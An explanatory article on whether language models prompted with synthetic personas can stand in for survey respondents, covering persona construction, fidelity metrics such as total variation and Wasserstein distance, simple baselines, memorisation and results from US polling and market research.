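# Can language models simulate diverse populations through synthetic personas, and where do they fail for non-Western cultures?

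## What is a synthetic persona, and how does a model answer as one?

A synthetic persona is a description of a real or invented person, given to a large language model so that it answers questions as that person would. The description may be a single phrase or run to thousands of words. Persona prompting means putting it in the model's instructions without changing the model itself. Researchers can create a synthetic population by repeating this with many descriptions chosen to match the make-up of a real population. This is usually called a silicon sample when its answers replace those of survey respondents. A digital twin is a persona based on detailed data about one identifiable participant, whose own answers can be used to check the model's.

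Political scientists, psychologists and market researchers use these methods, and a few companies specialize in running them. It is still unclear how closely the simulated answers match those of the people simulated, which is called fidelity. Fidelity can be high for a whole country but low for a group within it, or high for a group but low for the individuals in it.

### From next words to survey answers

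For each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, a language model produces the probability p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) that it follows the tokens so far. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To write a sentence, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

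A persona works in the same way. For example, the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in many countries, includes the question "How important is religion in your life?", with answers from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Given only the question, a model might assign answer 1 a probability of 0.3. If the prompt begins with "You live in Ghana", that probability will probably rise, because Ghana and religion are often mentioned together in the training text. The persona can only bring out associations the model already learned in training. It doesn't change the model or add answers from Ghanaians.

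### One question, step by step

The first step is to decide whom the personas represent. The simplest method is to copy real survey respondents. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) simulates Moldova by sampling people from the Moldovan part of the World Values Survey and turning each into a persona. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws whole census records, because sampling age, education and marital status from separate totals can produce improbable people, such as a nineteen-year-old widow with a doctorate. According to the same paper, the useful facts also depend on the question. For example, party loyalty matters for a vote, while a habit of careful reflection matters more for whether someone believes false news.

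The next step is to describe the persona. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, write the same facts in three formats: as an interview, in the second person ("Your sex is Male") and in the first person ("My sex is Male"). They assign each simulated respondent one format at random so that the result does not depend on one phrasing.

The prompt then gives the question, its response scale, and an instruction to reply with only a number. Most studies ask each question in a new prompt. Kumagae and Kaneko note that, among personas with identical demographics, this makes the answer to one question independent of the answer to another, so no persona in the sample has a coherent set of views. They therefore include up to three of the persona's earlier answers in each prompt.

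Researchers can record a persona's answer in two ways. The first is to have the model write an answer and then convert it into a survey code. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) did this once for each respondent and question, and had to discard replies that matched no option. Of 2,596 American respondents, 2,345 remained for one model and 2,359 for the other. The second is to read the probabilities of all the permitted answers, as Abels and colleagues do. These may also need processing. To get the probability of a vote for Donald Trump, Argyle and colleagues added up the probabilities of "Donald", "Trump", "TRUMP" and other variants, then rescaled the candidates' totals to sum to 1. Probabilities keep more information than a single answer. If a persona has 0.55 on "very important" and 0.45 on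 "rather important", keeping only the top answer records "very important" and loses the near-even split.

The last step is to weight and pool:

P(r | q) = Σₙ wₙ · p(r | q, πₙ)

Here q is the question, r an answer, πₙ the nth persona and wₙ the share of the population it represents; the shares sum to 1. Suppose 60 percent of a country is rural and 40 percent urban, and the rural persona gives "very important" a probability of 0.9 and the urban one 0.7. The pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. Repeating this for all four answers gives the response distribution, the share of the population that chooses each one. If the personas come from a random sample, the weights are equal and the formula is a plain average. Real surveys reach some groups more easily than others, so they usually come with weights to correct for this. Taday Morocho and colleagues acknowledge that they left these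 weights out, so their results may not represent the nation as a whole.

### Five kinds of persona

For one imaginary woman in Ghana, the text in front of the question could look like this.

| Kind of persona | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Country label | "Answer as someone living in Ghana would." |
| Demographic list | "You are a woman of 34. You finished secondary school. You work in sales. Your household income is low. You are Protestant." |
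| Life story | "I grew up in Kumasi, the third of five children, and left school when my father fell ill. My aunt taught me to sew…" |
| Values from a survey | "You put order and steady prices ahead of free speech. You think divorce is wrong, though you are not strict about everything." |
| Interview transcript | Several thousand words of recorded talk, then: "Answer the next question as this person would." |

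A persona that specifies only a country is easy to write, but it is identical for everyone in that country, so any variation in the answers has to come from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer.

Researchers commonly write a persona as a list of demographic attributes. Taday Morocho and colleagues fill in eight from each survey record (sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity) and leave out any attribute whose value is missing. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) uses much shorter lists, some as brief as "Chinese, Buddhist".

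Models usually write the life stories as well. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) prompted models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 replies. One begins "I am in my 60s and live in the same neighborhood". They used base models, which have learned only to continue text, because models further trained as assistants wrote short, evasive stories. A story may never mention income or schooling, so the researchers asked each persona demographic questions several times and treated the answers as probabilities. They then multiplied those probabilities to match stories to real respondents. A story with a 0.8 chance of belonging to a woman and a 0.5 chance of belonging to someone over 65 scores 0.4 as a match for a woman of 70. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes an open-source platform that packages all these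 steps.

To build value personas, Abels and colleagues take a respondent's answers to ten survey questions and have a language model turn each into a sentence beginning with "You". In the better versions of the instruction, they ask the model to hedge, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality does not imply a broadly conservative outlook. Because the persona already contains the respondent's answers to those ten questions, it has to be tested on others.

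Interviews give the most material. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The questions ranged from childhood and family to experiences of arrest, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The model's prompt contains a person's transcript and an instruction to imitate that person. These personas are digital twins in the strict sense, because the same people also filled in surveys. They are also costly, since each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. The study was conducted in English and in the United States.

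### Adapting, playing and predicting

A model can use the same description of a person for three different tasks. If the woman in Ghana is the user and mentions her age and religion while asking about school fees, a helpful model tailors its advice to her, perhaps by naming local schools. That advice is not evidence of what she would tell a pollster. If the prompt is "You are this woman, answer as yourself", the model plays her. If it is "Predict how this woman would answer", the model predicts her answer as an observer.

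The difference between playing a persona and predicting a person's answer matters when researchers pool the answers. Suppose 100 women fit the same description, and 60 say that religion is very important while 40 say it is rather important. The best prediction for each woman is "very important", which is right 60 times in 100, and no prediction from the same description can do better. But 100 such predictions make a population in which everyone agrees. If the model instead plays each woman well, its answers will split about 60 to 40, as the real women's do, but will match the individual women only about 52 times in 100 (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A method can therefore gain accuracy for individuals by distorting the distribution of answers in the group.

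Published prompts often blur the difference between answering as a person and predicting that person's answer. Abels and colleagues wrote fourteen wordings of the instruction. One tells the model to answer the survey "as yourself" and another begins with "Predict", but both ask for the most likely response, which is what a forecaster would give. The choice of wording changed the error they measured only modestly.

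### Where the idea came from

The term "silicon sampling" comes from *Out of One, Many*, a paper by Argyle and colleagues, political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. It circulated in 2022 and appeared in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which is now several generations old. The results are dated, but later researchers still use the paper's vocabulary and much of its procedure.

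Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, each tied to a particular kind of person, and that the right description could select among them. Earlier critics of language models had mostly treated bias as a single defect of the whole system. Argyle and colleagues used the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They explicitly limited their claim to groups rather than individuals.

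They used silicon sampling to correct for the known problem that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any population. If V is a vote and B a personal background, the overall vote is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds. The model's P(B) is skewed, so they replaced it with the mix of backgrounds in a national survey. The correction works only if P(V | B), the model's estimate of how people with each background vote, is right. This limit matters a great deal outside the West. For example, the model can be wrong about every Ghanaian persona even if the set of personas matches the census exactly.

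They set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity:

- Readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer key parts of the persona's background from its answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data.

They attached no numerical thresholds, and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

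Three studies followed, all on American politics. In one, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Republicans and Democrats, and 2,873 people judged the lists. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, both well above the 33 percent expected by chance.

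The best-known study used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 in 2012, against 0.404 among the respondents. In 2016 the figures were 0.432 and 0.477, and in 2020 they were 0.472 and 0.412. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was between 0.90 and 0.94 in all three years. These high correlations are not very surprising, because the personas included party identification and ideology, which strongly predict how someone votes. The simulated vote matched the reported one for 97 percent of strong partisans, but for only 59, 62 and 53 percent of pure independents in the three years, where chance would give 50. Argyle and colleagues reply, fairly, that independents are hard for anyone to predict, but they are also the people for whom the model had to rely on the rest of the description.

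The third study gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions and asked it to predict the twelfth. The strength of the links between answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by 0.026 on average. This close match is good evidence for the fourth criterion, in one country and one field.

### WEIRD societies and the World Values Survey

Most psychological research has studied societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which psychologists call WEIRD. Success with American voters shows only that a method works for one WEIRD population.

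For wider tests, researchers mostly use the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered almost 100 countries. They usually compare personas with the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists its themes, which include trust, religion, ethics, well-being and political participation. Interviewers ask the questions in the respondent's native or dominant language. Each respondent's answers are publicly available, so a researcher can build a persona from some of a person's answers and check it against the rest. The survey is an imperfect benchmark because respondents are inconsistent and some give the answer that sounds respectable.

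Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condensed the survey into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, personal freedom and a say in public life. Answers to ten survey questions determine a country's position, and the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on those questions.

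Abels and colleagues used the map to pick difficult test cases, choosing nine places on its outer edge, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Colombia. They also warn that because the framework is famous, models may have been trained on a good deal of text about it and could do better on these values than on less documented ones. A country's place on the map is an average, so a simulated Ghana could land on the right spot even if all its personas answered alike.

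## How is a simulated population compared with a real one?

When researchers call a simulated population "accurate", they can mean at least five things:

- The average answer is right.
- The spread is right, so that personas disagree as much as people do.
- The differences between groups are right, for example between rural and urban Ghanaians.
- The links between opinions are right. If religious people also tend to oppose divorce, so do religious personas.
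- Each individual's answer is right. Researchers can check this only when every persona copies a real respondent.

Success at one kind of comparison does not imply success at another, and researchers have used some kinds more often than others. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reviews 27 studies that compared simulated answers with human ones. Of these, 23 looked at the answers to single questions and 19 at differences between groups, but only six looked at individuals and five at the links between answers.

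### One question, two distributions

Suppose a question has four possible answers, numbered 1 to 4. The table shows how answers are distributed among human respondents, in a simulation, and in an equal split, which needs no model.

| | Humans | Simulation | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Answer 2 | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Answer 3 | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| Answer 4 | 30% | 5% | 25% |
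| Mean | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Total variation distance from humans | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance from humans | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from humans | 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Spread ratio | 1 | 0.46 | 1.19 |

The mean answer is 2.9 for both the humans (0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4) and the simulation (0.15 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.05 × 4). A study that compared only means would report a perfect match, even though nobody in the simulation gives answer 1 and only 5% give answer 4.

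Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Here it is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.40, so 40 percent of the simulated people would have to change their answer to match the human distribution.

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, also counts how far the simulated people would have to move. The calculation adds up each group's shares from the bottom of the scale, then sums the gaps between the two groups' running totals. Among the humans, 10 percent answer 1, 30 percent answer 2 or lower, and 70 percent answer 3 or lower. In the simulation the figures are 0, 15 and 95 percent. The gaps are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, which sum to 0.50, so the average simulated person has to move half a scale point. The difference between this measure and total variation distance matters on ordered scales. If a simulation turned all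 the humans' 4s into 3s, the total variation distance would be 0.30, the same as if it turned them into 1s. The Wasserstein distance would be 0.30 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with the average of the two. If P is the human distribution, Q the simulated one and M = (P + Q) / 2, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(r) log₂[P(r) / M(r)] + ½ Σ Q(r) log₂[Q(r) / M(r)]

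summed over the answers r. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the answers, as Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, which uses it to measure whether differences between countries survive simulation.

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, where standard deviation is the typical distance of an answer from the mean. In the example, the ratio is 0.44 / 0.94, or about 0.46. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers vary too little, which is called under-dispersion. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) shows why the ratio should be reported separately. When Özkan artificially compressed a human distribution, it still scored 88 out of 100 on a scale derived from total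 variation, but its spread ratio fell to 0.89.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, and papers calculate it in two ways. Some average the gaps between the simulated and real shares for each answer option, which gives 20 percentage points in the example. Others average the gaps in scale points between each persona's answer and the real person's, which can't be calculated from the table alone.

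### From totals to individuals

The table does put a lower bound on that individual error. However one pairs the simulated people with the real ones, at most 60 percent can match exactly (1 minus the total variation distance), and the mean absolute error is at least 0.50 (the Wasserstein distance). If the pairing is random, about 37 percent match and the error is 0.78. The same simulated population could therefore predict individuals fairly well or quite poorly.

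A low error also does not show that a simulation can tell people apart. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over events at 2 and 4 out of 7. Personas built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while personas with more information might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers have an average error of one point, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

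Individual-level correlation measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a question have personas that also gave higher answers. It ranges from −1 to 1. For one outcome that Peng and colleagues tested, richer personas raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.892 to 0.907. But correlation can be perfect even when every answer is wrong, as when two people answer 2 and 4 and their personas answer 3 and 5. Some researchers instead calculate correlation across all the questions one person answered. This usually gives a higher figure, because some questions get high answers from nearly everyone and even a generic persona will follow that pattern.

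Demographics often leave much of the variation between people unexplained. Gligorić's slide presentation *Valid Survey Response Simulations* gives an example from a dietary survey of white American women aged 66 to 70 who weigh 60 to 70 kilograms and follow no special diet. Their intake on the day surveyed ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. A model given only this profile may estimate the group's mean well, but it cannot predict each woman's intake.

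### Groups and linked opinions

A simulation can produce an accurate total because its errors cancel out. Suppose two groups of equal size support a policy at 30 and 70 percent, and a simulation gives 50 percent for both. The total is exactly right, but the simulation misses the 40-point gap between the groups. Hou and Wang work through a less obvious case with the same two groups. The simulation overestimates support by 10 points in each, but it also draws 70 percent of its personas from the less supportive group. Its total is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52 percent, close to the true 50. Correcting the mix of personas to match the census makes the total less accurate, raising it to 60 percent, because the skewed mix had offset most of the overestimate.

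A simulation can lose the links between opinions just as easily. If half of a population says yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, and the same people say yes to both, the answers correlate perfectly. A simulation that gets both totals right but answers each question independently would show zero correlation.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) simulated ten groups from the World Values Survey, including Germans, Latin Americans and people in the Middle East. Fine-tuning a model on text written by each group brought its answer shares closer to the human ones than persona prompting did. Persona prompting came slightly closer to the human correlations between answers to different questions, though neither method matched them. The researchers correlated group averages, so their result concerns how opinions vary together across groups and gives little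 evidence of whether any one persona holds a coherent set of views.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports distribution, structure and individual accuracy separately for a fine-tuned simulator. The mean absolute error was 0.61 both for all 1,392 respondents and for the 215 conservatives among them, so the error alone would not show that the simulator worked less well for conservatives. The score for relationships between variables was 0.85 for all respondents but 0.40 for conservatives, and the individual correlation was 0.37 for all respondents but 0.17 for conservatives.

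### What a persona has to beat

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without a much simpler method for comparison. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. Random answers scored 0.629. The language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. Those facts added only 0.012, but a reader who saw only the final score might attribute much more of the accuracy to them.

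The equal split in the table is also an easy baseline to beat, but the example simulation does worse than it on everything except the mean. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scores models against the equal split. In its simplest form, the score is 100 × (1 − TVD of the model / TVD of the equal split), so the example would score 100 × (1 − 0.40 / 0.20) = −100. Of the 45 models tested across 20 datasets, ten scored below zero. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, scored 40.8.

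A more demanding baseline predicts the national average for every group, or the most common answer for every individual. If a persona of a rural Ghanaian woman matches the answers of rural Ghanaian women no better than Ghana's national average does, the description has not improved the prediction. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Park and colleagues found that demographic personas were right 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for always choosing the sample's most common answer.

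Language models can also be compared with simple statistical models. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) built a lookup table from half of the respondents to the World Values Survey and tested it on people from the other half. For each person, the table gave the most common answer among people of the same country, age, sex, education and type of settlement. It was right 39 percent of the time, while the four language models tested were right between 17 and 28 percent of the time. When asked for a whole distribution of answers instead, three of the four models came within a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.05 of the human distribution.

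In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared simulated answers with those 263 Lithuanian employees gave to a questionnaire on work and attitudes to change. They combined answer distributions, correlations, reliability and several other properties into a score from 0 to 1. The best of 37 language models scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that generates artificial respondents with realistic answer shares and correlations, scored 0.82 after being fitted to other respondents' answers. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

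These comparisons are a little unfair to the language models, because the statistical methods had access to human answers to the same test questions. They are still the right comparison for a researcher who has such data. Where nobody has run a survey, as in many poorer countries, researchers have no lookup table to use instead of a language model, but they also can't check whether the personas are right.

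### Asking the same people again

People are not fully consistent in their answers, so a perfect score is not a sensible target for a simulation. Researchers measure this consistency, called test-retest reliability, by asking the same people the same questions again. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time. Consistency also depends on the type of question. Their personality scores correlated at 0.95 between the two sessions, compared with 0.76 for opinion questions with ordered answers.

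Some researchers divide a simulation's accuracy by human consistency. Peng and colleagues mention two earlier studies of digital twins that reported 85 and 88 percent by this measure. Dividing this way can make a weak method look better than it is. With the figures from Park and colleagues, demographic personas reach 60.4 / 79.5 = 76 percent of human consistency, but always choosing the most common answer reaches 75 percent.

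A similarity score is clearer when both ends of its scale have a fixed meaning. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), a study of economic games, gives a simulation 0 if it does no better than an uninformed guess and 100 if it matches the human data as closely as another human sample of the same size would be expected to. The upper end is not a perfect match because two human samples never agree exactly.

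Personas also need to be asked the same questions twice. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) simulated three American surveys and found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among people. Making the model answer more randomly, or telling it that real people hold mixed views, reduced this excess correlation. But random answers weaken every correlation, and for one model the personas adjusted in these ways were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as people who answered again after ten days. When the researchers forced these personas to be consistent, the improvement disappeared. Human retests are also imperfect, since some people change their minds within ten days and others may remember their earlier answers.

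### Simulation or memory?

If a survey's results appeared online before a model was trained, a close match may show only that the model learned them. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports stronger signs of memorisation for two widely cited questionnaires, on personality and on values, than for two less cited ones. Özkan's memorisation tests raise the same doubt about results for Turkish subgroups.

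It is hard to rule out that a model matches survey results from memory. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), researchers asked a model 180 times for published figures from named surveys, and every time it replied that it could not reliably recall them. The model was therefore probably not copying tables, but it could still have learned the approximate figures and adjusted from them. Comparing questions from before and after a model's training cutoff does not settle the matter either, because the two sets may differ in topic and difficulty. A better test uses new questions with unpublished human answers.

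### Limits of the human yardstick

Some interviews in the latest wave of the World Values Survey are now about nine years old, so the survey may be out of date. It is still one of the most recent and comprehensive sources available, as *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) notes in defending its use. But a mismatch between a simulated population and the survey may mean that the country has changed since the interviews, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) cautions that a good match to such data does not establish a match to any population living today.

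Translation is a more serious problem for comparisons outside the West. Comparing average values assumes what psychologists call measurement invariance, meaning that answers to the questions are related in the same way everywhere and reflect the underlying value equally strongly. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that the World Values Survey's value scales lack this property outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A simulation could therefore reproduce Jordan's published score without reproducing what Jordanians value. Researchers add another mismatch when they prompt a model in English and compare its answers with interviews in other languages. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same personas their questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English, and the answers differed by 0.26 scale points on average.

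People also differ in how they use a rating scale. Some tend to agree with any statement, and some prefer the ends or the middle. Where these habits vary between countries, they account for part of the apparent difference in values. The Lithuanian personas used a narrower part of the scale than humans did, with a standard deviation of 0.79 within a single persona's answers, compared with 1.19 within a single human's.

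Small groups are harder to compare because survey results for them are less precise. A result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way with 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, but about 14 points with 50. A national sample may contain no more than 50 older rural women without secondary schooling. Hu and colleagues tested groups defined by one characteristic, such as age, and left out combinations like women aged 30 to 49 because the human figures would have been too noisy.

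Adding personas does not correct a model's error, although it makes the result look more precise. Hou and Wang suppose that 45 percent of a population agrees with a statement while the model agrees 50 percent of the time. A standard 95 percent confidence interval calculated from 100 simulated answers will contain the true figure 81 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will contain the true figure only 11 percent of the time, because the interval is narrower but still centered near 50 percent.

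Survey weights seem to matter less, at least for the questions Chen and colleagues checked. Applying the official weights shifted the distributions of human answers by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.0003, far less than the models' errors.

Many countries are missing from the survey altogether. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. To study change over time, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) required at least three waves since about 1999, including the latest, and 40 places qualified.

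## How well do demographic personas reproduce opinion in the United States?

Personas should work better for Americans than for almost anyone else, because models are trained on a great deal of English text about American politics and pollsters have published decades of results for building and checking personas. On familiar questions, such as whether people approve of the president, simulated national totals often come within a few percentage points of real polls. Errors are much larger on unfamiliar questions and for smaller groups. In several tests, adding the demographic description improved accuracy little or not at all.

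### Early warnings

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. Without a persona, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Models trained further on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The models matched people over 65 and widowed people especially badly. Telling a model which group to answer for improved the match only modestly, and the models still matched some groups better than others.

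Part of this pattern may have little to do with opinions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 39 models, without personas, on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers, and models tended to pick whichever option was labelled "A". After the researchers corrected for this, the answers were close to evenly split, so they most resembled those of whichever group was most evenly divided. If one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10, an even split is 5 points from the first and 40 from the second, even if the model has no information about either group. Because the study didn't use personas, it doesn't show that they fail, but it is a good reason to shuffle the options in any study.

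In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) built personas from the characteristics of real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. They had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate 11 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as each respondent would. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the personas' ratings varied less than people's.

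The relationships between traits and ratings were often wrong as well. Regression estimates how much a rating changes with one trait, such as age, when the other traits stay the same. Of the regression coefficients from the simulated data, 48 percent differed significantly from those from the human data, and 32 percent of the ones that differed had the opposite sign. A researcher could conclude that older people like a group more when they like it less, even though the average rating is about right.

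Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes in wording affected the answers, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. Sensitivity to the prompt is still a problem. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing only the order of the facts they gave a model about respondents could move estimates of national opinion by ten points or more.

Changes in synthetic responses over time may be a smaller problem now. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a summary on the blog of the German research group CRC TRR 190, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues that repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and recruited three human samples for comparison. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing the human results.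 But three weeks is a short test, and a company can replace the model behind a product at any time.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Some of the best evidence for personas comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of human respondents and so has a commercial interest in finding fault with synthetic ones. In June 2025 Verasight polled 1,500 American adults, then gave several models each person's demographic and political characteristics and had them answer as that person. The questions covered Donald Trump's approval rating, the "generic ballot" (which party's candidate a person would support for Congress) and a new question about housing zoning.

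Errors on the two political questions ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), which quotes the report. Even the most accurate model put disapproval of Trump too high. It also almost never answered "don't know", whereas about 3 percent of people did.

Verasight's later article *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's error of about 4 points on Trump approval as slightly larger than the expected difference between two human surveys. That is promising for a new method. However, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that the models predicted public attitudes badly on less common questions.

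Two factors likely explain the difference. Party loyalty largely determines what Americans think of a president, so a persona that includes political characteristics already contains most of the answer. Models also learn from published polls, so they can roughly estimate the president's overall approval. Neither party loyalty nor published polls help much in predicting answers to a new question about zoning.

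Verasight found that neither newer models nor additional data consistently reduced the errors, and that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the smaller, older GPT-4o-mini. All three models are now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. But it does show that a model can improve at mathematics or programming without getting better at predicting public opinion.

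The Pew Research Center reached a more negative conclusion in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The simulated answers estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the personas tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, which hides minority views that a pollster would want to know about.

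Pew's conclusion about Republicans fits its May 2026 summary of existing studies, including some of its own, as showing that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Prolific, which recruits human participants for researchers, concluded from a test with 996 Americans that synthetic respondents cannot replace human measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Pew, Verasight and Prolific all depend on human respondents for their work. This gives them the data to run such tests but also a stake in the result, so more of the evidence should come from researchers without one.

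### Ranking products

The best-known favourable result comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Aslak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at Colgate-Palmolive and the data consultancy PyMC Labs. They simulated 57 surveys about personal care products, for which they had 9,300 human responses. Colgate-Palmolive has a financial interest in personas working, because they could replace consumer surveys it pays for.

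Maier and colleagues found that asking a model directly for a rating from 1 to 5 produced unrealistic distributions, so they had each persona write a short reply about whether it would buy a product. Software then compared the reply with five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale, and assigned more probability to the points whose sentences were closer in meaning. For a lukewarm reply, it might assign most of the probability to 3 and some to 2 and 4. These distributions were much closer to the human ones.

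Their headline figure is 90 percent. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives it more exactly, as 90.2 percent "correlation attainment" for GPT-4o. It does not mean that 90 percent of the answers were right. To calculate it, Maier and colleagues took the average purchase intention in each survey, once for people and once for personas, and correlated the two sets of averages. They divided the result by the correlation they would expect between two groups of human respondents:

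correlation attainment = r(personas, people) / r(people, people)

If two human groups correlated at 0.80 and the personas correlated with people at 0.72, the score would be 0.72 / 0.80 = 90 percent. The score therefore measures how well personas rank products by appeal, compared with how well a second human sample would rank them. This is useful to a company choosing which of 57 ideas to develop.

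The correlation doesn't measure the level of demand, since it would be the same if the personas rated every product a full point too high. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, found large errors of this kind when they simulated a coffee survey for Verasight. The simulated figures for brand awareness, usage and demand were wrong by an average of 19.8 points. The simulation greatly overestimated heavy coffee drinking and purchases of particular brands, and inflated the figures for well-known brands.

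The two results are compatible, because a simulation that put every brand 20 points too high would have an average error of 20 points and still rank the brands perfectly. Simulations don't always overestimate, however. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* also describes a study of laptops by Brand and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for storage and memory were 64 to 90 percent of the human figures. In either case, a company would need human data to decide how much to manufacture or what to charge.

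### An election the model had not seen

Most tests of American opinion use polls or elections that took place before the model's training ended, so a good result may come partly from memory. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns avoided this by forecasting 14 Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 vote.

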